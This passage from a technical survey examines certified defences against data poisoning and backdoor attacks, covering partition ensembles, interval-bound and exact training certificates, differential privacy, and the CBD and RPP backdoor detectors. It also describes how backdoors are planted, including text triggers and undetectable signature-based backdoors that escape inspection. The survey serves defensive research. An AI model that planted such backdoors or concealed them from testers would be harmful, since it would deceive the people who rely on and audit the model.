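On MNIST with a one-pixel trigger, PECAN with 3,000 parts had about the same ordinary accuracy as BagFlip and higher certified accuracy at every level of poisoning. With 600 parts, its certified accuracy was higher only up to 0.23% poisoned images. An ensemble of 600 models cannot certify more than 300 insertions or deletions, or 150 altered images (0.25% of the training set). PECAN also certified significantly more than BagFlip on CIFAR-10 and EMBER, although its certified radii there are small.

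Zhang and colleagues then tested PECAN against actual attacks. In the malware experiment, the attacker altered 0.1% of EMBER's training examples and changed three features of each malicious program at test time to make it look harmless. According to the researchers' summary, the attack success rate fell from 66.37% to 2.19% with PECAN, but the undefended rate is 67.16% in their detailed results, shown below. The first three columns cover malware with the trigger, and the last covers all test programs without it.

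| Defence | Attack success | Correct | Abstained | Correct without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.16% | 32.84% | – | 98.37% |
| Isolation Forest (a filter) | 28.74% | 71.26% | – | 94.16% |
| Partition voting | 33.91% | 41.89% | 24.20% | 79.06% |
| CROWN-IBP on one model | 6.64% | 28.87% | 64.49% | 62.04% |
| PECAN | 2.19% | 29.46% | 68.35% | 42.44% |
| PECAN, forced to answer | 25.47% | 74.53% | – | 89.15% |

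Most of PECAN's improvement comes from abstaining. When it cannot abstain, the attack succeeds on 25.47% of the malware, slightly less often than against Isolation Forest, which has no certificate. The attacker altered 600 of 600,000 examples, which count as 1,200 insertions or deletions. PECAN abstains so often because certifying an answer against that many changes requires at least 2,700 of the 3,000 base models to give the same certified vote.

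The remaining 2.19% consists of malware that PECAN certified as harmless. Because the attack stayed within the certified budgets, the theorem implies that models trained on clean data would have given these programs the same wrong label even without the trigger.

In the image experiments, the attacker poisoned 0.2% of the training images in the style of *BadNets*. PECAN reduced the average attack success rate over two tasks from 90.24% to 0.67%. In the task of telling aeroplanes from birds, where the trigger was an 8 × 8 patch, the rate fell from 95.54% to 0.87%. PECAN labelled 22.86% of the triggered images correctly and abstained on more than three quarters of them. Partition voting alone left the attack success rate at 6.21% and labelled slightly more of the images correctly (24.60%).

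On MNIST, PECAN had the same results as partition voting, with 0.46% attack success, 80.93% correct and 18.61% abstentions. The image experiments used PatchGuard++, a check designed for patches, which the researchers tuned for the best trade-off between accuracy and attack success. On MNIST, the best setting accepted every vote, so the low attack success rate there is evidence for splitting the training data rather than for the joint guarantee.

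PECAN's radius takes almost no time to compute from the votes, but checking the votes is slow for large networks. With CROWN-IBP as the checker, PECAN works only for simple networks. A more precise checker took 42 minutes to certify one image from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, with 100 larger models.

Adding noise to the test input can replace these checks. Rose and Oprea describe such a scheme from *Provable robustness against backdoor attacks via the primal-dual perspective on differential privacy* (Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2026). The defender trains one model on each part of the data, without noise, then classifies noisy copies of the test input with models picked at random. Suppose there are 1,000 parts, the attacker corrupts 50 of them, and the trigger's ℓ₂ size is half the standard deviation of the noise. The trigger alone could shift up to 20% of an uncorrupted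 model's votes. Together, the poison and the trigger can shift at most 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.24 of all votes, so a lead of more than 48 percentage points is safe. The defender can reuse the models for any number of inputs, but has to classify many noisy copies of each one.

### Splitting the features or the words

PECAN can withstand at most one change to the training data for every two models it trains. Splitting the features instead of the examples removes this limit. *Feature Partition Aggregation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) gives each base model all the training examples but only its own share of the features. A trigger that changes three features can reach at most three models, both in training and at test time. The other models get the same data as they would without an attack, so the attack cannot overturn a lead of more than six votes, however many training examples carry the trigger.

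Feature splitting suits the malware attack, which changed the same three features everywhere. Zhang and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 0.72% for feature splitting and 2.19% for PECAN. Feature splitting also gave a certified, correct answer for 76.41% of the programs without a trigger, compared with 42.44% for PECAN. Each model can still learn something useful from a fraction of EMBER's 2,351 features.

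The certificate bounds the number of different features the attacker changes across the whole attack, not the number changed in each example. An attacker who whitens one pixel per image, a different one each time, stays within an ℓ₀ budget of 1 on every image. But after 100 images, the attacker may have changed 100 different pixels and affected 100 models. An ensemble of 56 models, the size Zhang and colleagues used for MNIST, can certify against at most 28 changed pixels. PECAN's certificate still applies to a moving trigger, because its data budget allows any change to a poisoned example and its trigger budget allows the changed pixels to be anywhere.

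Feature splitting has difficulty with images even when the trigger stays in one place. A 4 × 4 patch changes 16 pixels, so the winning label needs a lead of at least 32 of the 56 votes, yet each model uses only 14 pixels of a digit. The test with aeroplanes and birds used 256 models, each given four pixels, and an 8 × 8 patch. Feature splitting abstained on every image in both tasks, with or without a trigger. Zhang and colleagues also note that the method does not cover label changes or the insertion and removal of examples. A false label reaches all the base models, because each trains on every example.

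Text needs a different way of dividing the input, because if each model saw the words at certain positions, inserting one word at the start of a sentence would shift all the others and could affect every model. *TextGuard* (Pei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a hash of each word to assign it to a group. Each base model trains only on its group's words from each sentence, and the defender splits the test sentence in the same way.

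A two-word trigger can therefore affect at most two models, wherever the attacker inserts the words and however often they appear. If 9 models out of 12 vote "positive" and 3 vote "negative", the trigger can reduce the lead to 7 against 5 but cannot reverse it. This guarantee can fail if the attacker uses many different trigger words, because each one may affect another model. Dividing the words into more groups can protect against longer triggers, but each model then receives fewer words. In a film review, for example, "not" and "funny" may end up in different groups, so that no model receives both.

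## Certifying a single training run

Partition voting, bagging and noise all require the defender to build an ensemble. Their proofs rely on counting the ensemble's votes, so they don't apply to a single ordinary model. The alternative is to trace how poisoned data could affect training and work out which models could result.

### An interval around every parameter

Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, do this by keeping a lower and an upper limit for every parameter. Both limits start at the parameter's initial value, which the attacker cannot change. Ordinary training takes a batch of examples and computes a gradient for each one, which gives the direction in which its loss rises fastest. It then averages the gradients and moves the parameters a small step the opposite way. The method repeats this calculation with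 ranges instead of single numbers:

1. For each example in the batch, bound the gradient over all parameter values within the current limits. This accounts for poison in earlier batches.
2. Bound it again on the assumption that the attacker has altered this example too, as far as the budget allows.
3. For each parameter, find the n examples whose alteration could do the most damage. Use the second bound for those and the first bound for the rest.
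4. Average the bounds. Move the lower limit by the highest possible gradient and the upper limit by the lowest.

When training ends, the parameter limits contain every model that an attack within the budget could have caused. To certify a prediction, the defender runs interval bound propagation on the test input, with ranges for the parameters as well as the neurons. If one label's range of scores lies entirely above every other label's range, every model within the limits predicts that label. The defender can also cover a trigger by giving the test input a range. The guarantee then covers poisoning and the trigger jointly, because the cleanly trained model also lies within the limits.

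The poison budget n is the maximum number of examples the attacker can alter in each batch. A certificate for n = 100 therefore covers 100 poisoned examples in the whole training set, and also an attacker who alters 100 in every batch. The defender can leave the training algorithm unchanged if the attacker can change inputs and labels only by a stated amount. But if the attacker can insert arbitrary examples, the defender has to clip the gradients (cap their size), because one extreme example could otherwise move the parameters any distance.

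### One parameter and one false label

Suppose a model predicts y as θx, where θ is its only parameter and starts at 0. The loss is half the squared error, so the gradient for one example is (θx − y)x. The batch contains ten examples, all with x = 1 and y = 1, and the learning rate is 0.5. Without poison, θ moves halfway to 1 at every step.

The attacker can change one label by up to 1. This moves the average label to somewhere between 0.9 and 1.1, so the average gradient lies between θ − 1.1 and θ − 0.9. At the first step θ is 0, and the new value is between 0.45 and 0.55. At the second step, the lowest possible gradient is 0.45 − 1.1 = −0.65 and the highest is 0.55 − 0.9 = −0.35. The new limits are

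- lower: 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.625
- upper: 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.875

| Step | θ without poison | Computed limits | Values the attacker can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.63 to 0.88 | 0.68 to 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.64 to 1.11 | 0.79 to 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.31 to 1.63 | 0.87 to 1.07 |
| 10 | 1.00 | −4.67 to 6.67 | 0.90 to 1.10 |

Training actually pulls the possible models together, because a model with a higher θ has a higher gradient and so moves further down. The computed limits don't reflect this, because the lower limit moves by a gradient that only a model at the upper limit could have, and vice versa. Each step turns a gap of w between the limits into a gap of 1.5w + 0.1, so the gap grows exponentially even though the attacker's real influence levels off.

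A batch of 100 examples with one false label would make every gap ten times smaller, but the growth would cancel that reduction in about six steps. The bound is also looser for a network with many parameters, because the method picks the n most harmful examples separately for each parameter, while a real attack must use the same set for all of them.

### How far the intervals reach

This growth limits where the method works. Sosnin and colleagues note that useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer passes over the data than usual. The bounds also tend to weaken exponentially with network depth, and they are looser for tasks with many classes than for two-class or regression tasks. In an experiment on household electricity use, with batches of up to 10,000 readings, the bounds on error were looser for wider and deeper networks and tighter for larger batches.

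False labels have an especially large effect on the bounds in classification, because a flipped label changes all the way from 0 to 1. On a small two-class problem, five flipped labels per batch widened the bounds about as much as 200 slightly altered inputs.

The most informative test used retinal scans, which the model had to classify as normal or abnormal. Sosnin and colleagues first trained a network without the rarest abnormal class, drusen. They then fine-tuned its last layer on batches of 6,000 scans, half of which showed drusen, and treated the drusen scans as suspect. A defender could avoid the suspect scans by keeping the first network, so a certificate is useful only if it guarantees better accuracy than that network already has.

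For attacks that changed pixel values by up to 0.02, the guarantee fell below this level at about 500 altered scans per batch. For attacks that only falsified labels, it fell below this level at about 600, or 20% of the drusen scans. Both numbers are far larger than the nine insertions that partition voting could certify on CIFAR-10. But the image changes are faint, there are only two classes, and the fine-tuning affects only one layer.

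The result for backdoors was much weaker. Even with no poison, allowing each pixel of the test scan to change by 0.009 brought certified accuracy below 50%. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is just over two steps on the usual 0–255 scale. Sosnin and colleagues conclude that the model is highly susceptible to small changes at test time. That may be true, but loose bounds would also produce a low certified accuracy. The paper suggests using a more precise check on the test input.

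They also fine-tuned a network that predicts steering angles from a car's camera, using video with difficult lighting and possibly false labels. Fine-tuning improved accuracy on the new video. However, the guaranteed limit on the error rose with the number of suspect labels, at a rate that depended strongly on how much each label could change.

On MNIST, where comparison with other methods was possible, the attacker could only flip labels. For small numbers of flips, a single interval-bounded model did better than Rosenfeld and colleagues' smoothed linear classifier. Partition voting with 3,000 models did at least as well at every number of flips.

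### Exact answers for small models

A certification method is sound if every certificate it issues is valid, and complete if it certifies every guarantee that holds. The interval method is sound but not complete. After ten steps in the example, θ is positive whatever the attacker did, but the limits the method computes allow negative values, so it cannot certify this.

In 2026 Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, presented a method that is both. They write the attack, the training and the test as a single optimisation problem, in which some unknowns are ordinary numbers and others can only be 0 or 1. It contains:

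- for each training example, its possibly altered input and label, and a 0-or-1 variable that records whether the attacker altered it, with at most n of these equal to 1
- for each training step, all the parameters, neuron values and gradients, and a 0-or-1 variable for whether each neuron is active
- equations that tie the parameters at each step to those at the step before
- the final model's predictions, and the quantity the attacker wants to maximise, such as the number of test errors

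These equations prevent a solver from combining one model's parameter value with another model's gradient. In the one-parameter example, the solver would find the true range of 0.90 to 1.10.

The solver searches for more damaging attacks while also proving upper limits on the damage any attack could do. When the damage from the best attack it has found equals the upper limit, that attack is the worst possible and the guarantee is exact. If the solver runs out of time first, the upper limit is still a valid certificate, though not an exact one.

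The experiments used only linear models, with up to an hour of computation per problem. The largest problem, a regression on diabetes data, had 320 training examples with ten features each. The attacker could change 50 of the labels by up to 0.5, and the solver found the attack that kept the training loss as high as possible. This attack made the loss swing up and down instead of settling.

On a two-class problem with 100 training points, the solver could prove its answer exact only for up to five label flips. There are about 75 million ways to choose five labels from 100 and about 1.2 billion ways to choose six, and the solver's upper limits also become looser as more flips are allowed. For up to about four flips, the researchers could also find the exact answer by retraining the model on every possible combination.

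Interval-based and similar incomplete methods certified 0% accuracy on all these problems. The exact method is therefore useful for checking how much certified accuracy the faster methods lose, though it is far too slow for a practical image classifier. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues also explain how to add a trigger by letting the test inputs vary, but they do not include a trigger in their experiments.

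The interval and exact methods both assume fixed initial parameters and a fixed order of training examples. Each certificate therefore applies to one random seed, and training with another seed requires a new calculation.

### Treating a network as infinitely wide

Training is hard to analyse because each step changes the gradients that determine the next one. This difficulty almost disappears in a very wide network, because each parameter moves so little during training that the network's output changes almost linearly with the parameters. The gradients at the start of training are then enough to predict the result.

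The neural tangent kernel measures how similar two inputs are to a given network. It is the dot product of two gradients, each the gradient of the network's output with respect to all its parameters at one of the inputs. If the kernel is large, a training step on one input also changes the prediction for the other. In the limit of infinite width, the kernel stays the same throughout training, and the trained network is equivalent to a much simpler model that compares the test input with the training inputs.

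The simplest such model is least-squares regression, whose score is a weighted sum of the training labels. Suppose the weights for a test input are 0.35, 0.25, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10, and the labels are +1, +1, +1, +1 and −1. The score is 0.8, so the prediction is positive. Flipping the first label lowers the score by 0.7 to 0.1, and also flipping the second lowers it to −0.4. The prediction is therefore safe against any single flip but not every pair of flips, and a defender can calculate this without retraining the model.

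The published certificates use a support vector machine instead, a classifier that separates the classes by as wide a margin as possible. Its weights depend on the labels, so the defender has to solve an optimisation problem to find the worst attack. Rose and Oprea report that Sabanayagam and colleagues (2025) and Gosch and colleagues (2026) combine the kernel with linear programming to certify support vector machines and graph neural networks. Together, these certificates cover poisoning, backdoors and label flips.

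Graph neural networks classify linked items, such as papers connected by citations. Each prediction draws on an item's neighbours as well as its own features, so one poisoned item can affect many others. Splitting the items into separate training sets would cut these links, while a kernel can account for them.

The certificates are exact only for the infinitely wide network. For label poisoning, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues describe the method for graph networks as sound and complete for the kernel model, but warn that its guarantees may be incomplete for a network of finite width. More seriously, if the real network's scores differ from the kernel's, a prediction that is safe in the kernel model may not be safe in the network. To rule this out, a defender would need to bound the difference for every poisoned training set the attacker could produce. Sosnin and colleagues similarly note that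 the guarantees in an early version of Gosch and colleagues' work are deterministic only at infinite width.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy was designed to stop a model from revealing whether a particular person's record was in its training data. It randomises training so that adding or removing one record hardly changes the probability of any outcome. This also limits the effect of one poisoned example.

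In its strictest form, the definition applies to any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one added or removed example, and to any event, such as the model labelling a certain photograph "speed limit". It requires that

probability with D′ ≤ e^ε × probability with D.

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. If the attacker inserts r examples, one can imagine adding them one at a time, which gives a chain of datasets D₀, D₁, …, D_r. Each link multiplies the bound by e^ε, so

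probability with D_r ≤ e^ε × probability with D_(r−1) ≤ … ≤ e^(rε) × probability with D₀.

The last factor weakens the guarantee very quickly:

| Insertions or deletions | Factor for ε = 0.1 | Factor for ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 22,026 |
| 50 | 148 | 5 × 10²¹ |
| 100 | 22,026 | 3 × 10⁴³ |

With two labels, a majority prediction is safe as long as the factor times the rival label's share stays below one half. If 10% of training runs on clean data would give the rival label, the prediction is safe against 16 insertions at ε = 0.1 and one at ε = 1. Even if 1,000 models all agree, they can establish only that the rival's share is at most 0.7% (at α = 0.001), which makes the prediction safe against 42 insertions at ε = 0.1 and four at ε = 1. As in partition voting, the guarantee covers half as many alterations as insertions.

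Most private training algorithms for neural networks satisfy a weaker definition, which adds a small constant η to the right-hand side. (η is usually written δ, but δ here stands for the trigger.) This constant also accumulates along the chain, reaching η × (e^(rε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1) after r changes. For ε = 1 and η = 0.00001, it is 0.13 after ten changes and 0.95 after twelve, at which point the bound is no longer useful.

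Ma, Zhu and Hsu applied this kind of argument to poisoning in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019). As Rose and Oprea summarise it, their certificate covers a model's overall accuracy instead of single predictions. The same factor limits how much poisoning can increase the average error. If private training at ε = 0.1 gives an expected error of 10% on clean data, ten inserted examples can raise it to at most 27%.

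Liu, Cullen and colleagues extended the approach to single predictions in *Enhancing the Antidote* (2023). They used DP-SGD, the standard private training algorithm. At each step, it picks a random batch, clips each example's gradient to a maximum length and adds Gaussian noise to the sum. They analysed all r poisoned examples together to get a better result than the chain of factors gives.

Saxena and colleagues found that this analysis wrongly assumed that r poisoned examples could shift the sum of gradients no further than one could. Three poisoned examples in the same batch shift the sum three times as far if their clipped gradients point the same way. The corrected proof has to divide the noise strength by r, so the radii from the original analysis are not reliable.

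### Tracking the whole privacy curve

A training algorithm satisfies many pairs of ε and η, so a single pair describes it only roughly. Saxena and colleagues instead use its privacy profile, the curve that gives the smallest possible η for every ε. They compute it directly for r changes instead of chaining r separate bounds. They also treat each mix of insertions and deletions separately, because the worst case for one mix may be impossible for another.

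Their settings allow a rough estimate of the benefit. Each CIFAR-10 image has a chance of about 0.26% of entering a batch, and the noise is three times the maximum gradient length. Saxena and colleagues observe that with this much noise, each step behaves almost like adding plain Gaussian noise. Over eight passes through the data, one poisoned example then shifts the outcome by about 0.048 standard deviations, and r examples shift it r times as far. If the rival starts with a share q of the vote, it can reach at most

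Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + 0.048r).

For q = 0.7%, this stays below one half for up to 51 insertions. Applying the chain of factors to the pair ε = 0.15 and η = 0.00001, which describes the same training run, gives a limit of about 28 insertions. Other pairs give higher limits, but none reaches 51.

Longer training weakens this guarantee much more slowly than it weakens the interval bounds. The noise is independent at each step, so the attacker's total shift grows only with the square root of the number of steps. Doubling training to 16 passes would reduce the radius from 51 to about 36.

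A defender can extend the certificate to triggers by adding Gaussian noise to the test image as well. The combined shift is then the square root of the sum of the two squared shifts. In the same example, a trigger with an ℓ₂ size of twice the test noise's standard deviation reduces the radius from 51 insertions to about 30. Saxena and colleagues certified predictions against such joint attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, so the guarantee assumes that nobody had poisoned that network.

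Differential privacy limits the effect of poison on any one training run, but the certificate for a prediction depends on how often repeated runs predict the same label. To estimate this, the defender has to train many models, which Saxena and colleagues list as a limitation. A defender who trains only once, with differential privacy, knows that r poisoned examples can't raise the probability of a wrong label by more than the bound allows. They don't know what that probability was without poisoning, or whether their model is one that gives the wrong label.

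## Checking a finished model or dataset for backdoors

Someone who downloads a trained model or buys one from a supplier has no training run to protect, so they can only check whether the model already contains a backdoor. A certified detector guarantees that it will flag any backdoor that meets stated conditions, and that it will flag clean models at no more than a stated rate. It needs both guarantees, because a detector that flagged every model would meet the first.

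### Testing a model with noise

Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023) present CBD, which they call the first certified backdoor detector. The defender has the model and a few thousand clean images, but neither the training data nor any image with the trigger. The attacker may have trained the model in any way, which the certificates for training methods do not allow.

CBD detects a side effect of robust triggers. Attackers want their triggers to survive small disturbances such as blur, so the model has to give the target label to a region of images around each triggered one. If the trigger is small, this region extends close to the original image, so adding random noise to an ordinary photograph will often produce the target label even without the trigger.

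To measure this effect, CBD takes one image from each class, makes 1,024 noisy copies of each and records the share of copies that the model gives each label. It then averages each label's share over all the images, and the highest average is the model's score. Suppose there are four classes, and a clean model gives 85% of each image's copies the original label and 5% each of the others. Every label averages 25%, so the score is 0.25, the lowest possible with four classes. In a backdoored model, the target label might get 40% of the copies of the other three images and 85% of its own, which makes the score (3 × 0.40 + 0.85) / 4 ≈ 0.51.

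To set a threshold for suspicious scores, the defender trains about 100 "shadow models" of the same design on the clean images and scores them too. CBD flags the suspect model if it scores higher than at least 95 of them. But models trained on so few images sometimes have very high scores, which raise the threshold, so the defender can discard the highest scores as outliers. If the defender discards the top 20, CBD flags the suspect model if it scores higher than at least 76 of the original 100.

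### Which backdoors must set off the alarm

The guarantee uses the result from randomised smoothing that limits how quickly a label can lose votes as an image moves. Let Δ be the trigger's ℓ₂ size, σ the standard deviation of the noise and s the alarm threshold. Let π be the trigger's robustness, meaning the share of noisy copies that get the target label when the trigger is present. (If π or Δ varies between the test images, the theorem uses the smallest π and the largest Δ.) Removing the trigger moves each cloud of noisy copies by at most Δ, so the target label keeps a share of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(π) − Δ/σ) around every clean image. The score cannot be lower than this, so the alarm must go off if

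Δ < σ × (Φ⁻¹(π) − Φ⁻¹(s)).

With σ = 1 and a threshold of 0.4, this guarantee covers triggers up to a size of 2.58 if 99% of the noisy triggered copies get the target label, but only up to 0.51 if 60% do. Detection is therefore easier to certify for more reliable triggers. A trigger that works on only some classes can fall outside the guarantee, because one test image with a low π weakens the bound for all of them.

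The defender doesn't know π or Δ. If there is no alarm, they can conclude only that the model has no trigger that is both small and robust enough to satisfy the inequality.

Xiang and colleagues tested CBD on 50 backdoored models for each dataset, including SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. The triggers were faint patterns with an ℓ₂ size of at most 0.75, and each succeeded at least 90% of the time.

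| Data | Detected | Detection guaranteed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| SVHN | 100% | 84% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98% | 98% | 6% |
| TinyImageNet | 72% | 40% | 10% |

These are the best results over a range of noise levels and outlier settings, so they may overstate the method's performance. A second test used more familiar triggers and a noise level chosen from the shadow models alone. The table shows detection rates when the top 20% of shadow scores are discarded, with guaranteed detection rates in brackets.

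| Data | Small patch | Faint chessboard | Blended pattern | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 90% (15%) | 95% (85%) | 95% (35%) | 0% |
| SVHN | 95% (65%) | 100% (100%) | 90% (80%) | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 75% (25%) | 100% (100%) | 60% (40%) | 25% |

The patch covered only 2 × 2 pixels, or 3 × 3 on SVHN, but it changed them so much that its ℓ₂ size often exceeded the limit. CBD still usually found these patches, but without a guarantee.

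Discarding outliers weakens the guarantee on false alarms. With 100 shadow models, the theorem limits the false-alarm rate to 5.9% on average if the defender keeps all the scores, but only to 24.8% if they discard the 20 highest. On CIFAR-10, keeping all the scores eliminated the false alarms but reduced detection of the patch from 75% to 50%, and guaranteed detection from 25% to 5%.

The limit on false alarms also assumes that clean models trained on plenty of data tend to score no higher than the shadow models. This was true in the experiments, but a defender can't easily check it, because that would require well-trained models known to be clean, and a defender who had those could use them instead of the suspect one.

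CBD cannot detect WaNet, an attack that warps each image slightly, because WaNet's trigger does not survive noise well. Adding noise can therefore help stop the attack. When Xiang and colleagues classified each test image by a vote over 1,024 noisy copies, WaNet's success rate fell quickly with little loss of accuracy. They hope that every future attack can be either detected or disabled, depending on how well its trigger survives noise, with a guarantee in both cases. The current theorems do not cover every attack, since a large, robust patch can survive the noise and still be too big for CBD's guarantee.

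### Screening a dataset

A defender who receives a dataset instead of a model can look for the poisoned images and remove them. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, designed a certified method for this, aimed particularly at datasets in which some classes are much more common than others. It has three steps:

1. Train a preliminary model on the suspect data, so that it learns any backdoor.
2. Compare the model's label probabilities for each training image with those for three noisy copies. The score is the largest change in any label's probability, averaged over the copies.
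3. Score 100 images known to be clean, and flag every training image that scores no higher than the sixth-lowest of them.

The method assumes that a trigger dominates the prediction, so noise changes the model's predicted probabilities less for a poisoned image than for a clean one. On CIFAR-10 with equally common classes, it caught 89% to 99% of the poisoned images, depending on which of ten attacks the researchers used. When one class had 200 times as many images as each of the others, it caught 42% to 83%.

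Lin and colleagues state that detection is guaranteed if the trigger is large enough:

‖δ‖ ≥ σ × (Φ⁻¹(p − ζ) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

Here p is the probability of the target label on the triggered image, and q is an upper limit on the target label's share among noisy copies of the same image without the trigger. The remaining term, ζ, is an upper limit on the triggered image's score and is set to the flagging threshold.

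The proof does not establish this guarantee. It shows that the target label's average probability on noisy triggered copies is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + ‖δ‖/σ), so the score is at least p minus this bound. It then derives the minimum trigger size by assuming that the score is at most ζ. If ζ is the flagging threshold, this assumes that the method flags the image. The proof therefore shows that any trigger the method catches has at least the minimum size, but not that the method catches every trigger that large. It also implies that smaller triggers will escape, apart from chance variation between noisy copies.

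For example, with σ = 1, p = 0.99, q = 0.05 and a threshold of 0.5 (roughly the value Lin and colleagues report for balanced data), the minimum trigger size is 1.62. With a trigger of size 1, the target label's average probability on noisy copies is at most 0.26, so the score is at least 0.73 and the image passes as clean. With a trigger of size 2, the score is at least 0.35, so it could fall on either side of the threshold. If noise completely destroys the trigger's effect, the score is close to 1 and the image passes, however large the trigger is.

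The paper's certification rates of 84.5% to 100% are therefore best read as detection rates, meaning the share of poisoned images that the method flagged in tests of one attack with triggers of size 0.8 or more.

With 100 clean reference images, the bound on false alarms is 6%, but in the main experiments the method flagged up to 31.2% of the clean training images. The bound applies only if the inspected images and the reference images come from the same distribution. When the researchers gave both sets the same class balance, false alarms ranged from 0.5% to 13.7% in tests with *BadNets*-style attacks, but reached 23.0% with WaNet. Some of the remaining excess may arise because the preliminary model was trained on the images being inspected, which could make its predictions on them unusually stable. In a separate check with both sets drawn from held-out images, the false-alarm rate stayed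 below the bound.

When poison is rare, even a low false-alarm rate can mean discarding far more clean images than poisoned ones. Suppose 150 of 50,000 images are poisoned, and the method catches 98.5% of them with a 5.9% false-alarm rate, as it did against a *BadNets*-style attack on balanced CIFAR-10. The defender discards about 2,940 clean images to remove 148 poisoned ones, and two poisoned images remain. Partition voting on the filtered data would not automatically give a certificate against those two, because the preliminary model depends on every training image, and altering one image could change which others the filter removes.

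### Do smaller triggers work?

Lin and colleagues argue that triggers below their minimum size matter little in practice because they rarely work. In their tests on balanced MNIST, with 0.3% of the training images poisoned, nine kinds of attack with triggers smaller than 0.8 succeeded 14% to 36% of the time.

These failures depended on the amount of poison as well as the trigger's size. At the same poisoning rate, a trigger of size 4 succeeded only 39% of the time on balanced MNIST, and a trigger had to be size 8 to reach 90%. When Lin and colleagues instead poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, triggers smaller than 0.8 succeeded more than 90% of the time.

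The CBD experiments support the same conclusion. Their faint trigger patterns, no larger than 0.75, reached 90% success on four datasets with 7.8% to 15.3% of the training images poisoned. Xiang and colleagues generated a new attack whenever one failed, so their experiments show that small triggers can work, but not that most do. Together, the two papers suggest that a small trigger needs more poisoned images. That may deter an attacker who can slip only a few images into a large collection, but not one who supplies the whole dataset.

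RPP still caught 99.7% of the poisoned images in the small-trigger attack on balanced CIFAR-10, but only 46.5% when the classes were most unequal. The high rate is compatible with the proof because the minimum size depends on q. With the other numbers in the earlier example unchanged, the minimum falls below 0.8 if more than about 20% of the noisy copies of an untriggered image get the target label. CBD relies on the same effect.

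### Proving that no trigger exists

Both methods look for statistical signs of a backdoor. A verifier would instead try to prove that a trained network has no trigger up to a given size. It could do this by checking individual images with a method such as interval bounds. If the check shows, for 20 out of 100 images, that no change up to that size can produce the target label, then no trigger up to that size can succeed on more than 80 of the 100.

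This is also evidence about other images, provided the defender picked the 100 at random after the attacker had fixed the trigger. If a trigger works on 95% of all images, the chance that it fails on 20 or more of the 100 is less than one in a million. The defender has to repeat the calculation for every possible target label.

Checking each image separately is stricter than necessary, because a backdoor normally uses one trigger for many images. Suppose one image changes label only if the trigger brightens the last pixel, and another only if the trigger darkens it. Both images fail the individual check, yet no single trigger works on both. A verifier can instead put all the images into one optimisation problem with a shared trigger δ and compute an upper limit on how many of them any single δ could affect. This problem grows with the size of the network and the number of images, and precise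 checks are already slow for single images.

A network can fail verification even if nobody planted a backdoor in it. The bounds may be too loose, or the clean network may have a natural weakness that one pattern can exploit across many images. A successful proof rules out both planted triggers and natural weaknesses up to the stated size.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical test. Its example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company could keep a secret key that lets it turn any rejected application into an approved one by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the requested amount.

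A backdoor is undetectable in their sense if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem. They prove two main results:

- **Testing by queries.** If secure digital signatures exist, a malicious trainer can add a backdoor to any model. An efficient tester who can only submit inputs and read the outputs cannot find a single input on which the backdoored and original models differ, even with access to both.
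- **Inspecting the weights.** For certain training methods, a backdoor can stay hidden from a tester who has the full model and the training data. The trainer follows the prescribed method on the prescribed data and tampers only with its random numbers.

The second result covers random Fourier features, a method that trains a simple classifier on randomly chosen features of the input, and a similar network with one hidden layer. The proof for Fourier features assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. The proof for the network assumes that it is hard to find a small group of points that are all linked to each other, hidden in a large random graph. Neither proof covers the deep networks in common use.

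CBD's guarantee is compatible with the first result. CBD only queries the model, so a backdoor of this kind leaves the model's CBD score practically unchanged. If CBD would not have flagged the original model, it won't flag the backdoored one either. In that case, the trigger must fall outside the region CBD's guarantee covers, because it is too large or stops working when noise is added.

Because a verifier reads the weights, only the second result applies to it. A verifier that never wrongly certifies robustness cannot certify a backdoored network. If it is efficient, it must also almost always fail to certify honestly trained networks from the same method, because otherwise it could distinguish them from backdoored ones. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore see undetectable backdoors as a major obstacle to certifying robustness. Conversely, if an efficient verifier can regularly certify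 the networks an honest training method produces up to some trigger size, no one can hide a backdoor of that size from inspection of the weights.

### Defences that do not need detection

Goldwasser and colleagues discuss several ways to stop a backdoor without finding it. One is for the client to demand a mathematical proof that the company carried out the training correctly. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, since tampering with them is enough to plant a backdoor. Producing the proof would take the company considerably more work than the training itself, and the proof would not help a client who relies on the company to choose the training method.

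Researchers have shown that backdoors based on signatures can survive when the delivered model is trained a little further.

Another option is randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of each input and takes a majority vote. Its certificate holds even if a malicious company trained the classifier. But the client has to assume a limit on the trigger's size, and a company that knows the noise level can plant a backdoor with larger triggers.

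*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) describes a later method by Goldwasser and other researchers that removes backdoors without detecting them. In a simple case, the correct output f(x) is a linear function with no constant term, and the model computes it correctly on almost all inputs. Then f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for any r. The defender can choose r at random and query the model at x + r and r, neither of which is likely to activate the backdoor. Subtracting the second answer from the first gives the correct output for x, even if x contains the trigger. This requires knowing the form of the correct function, which nobody knows for tasks like recognising photographs.

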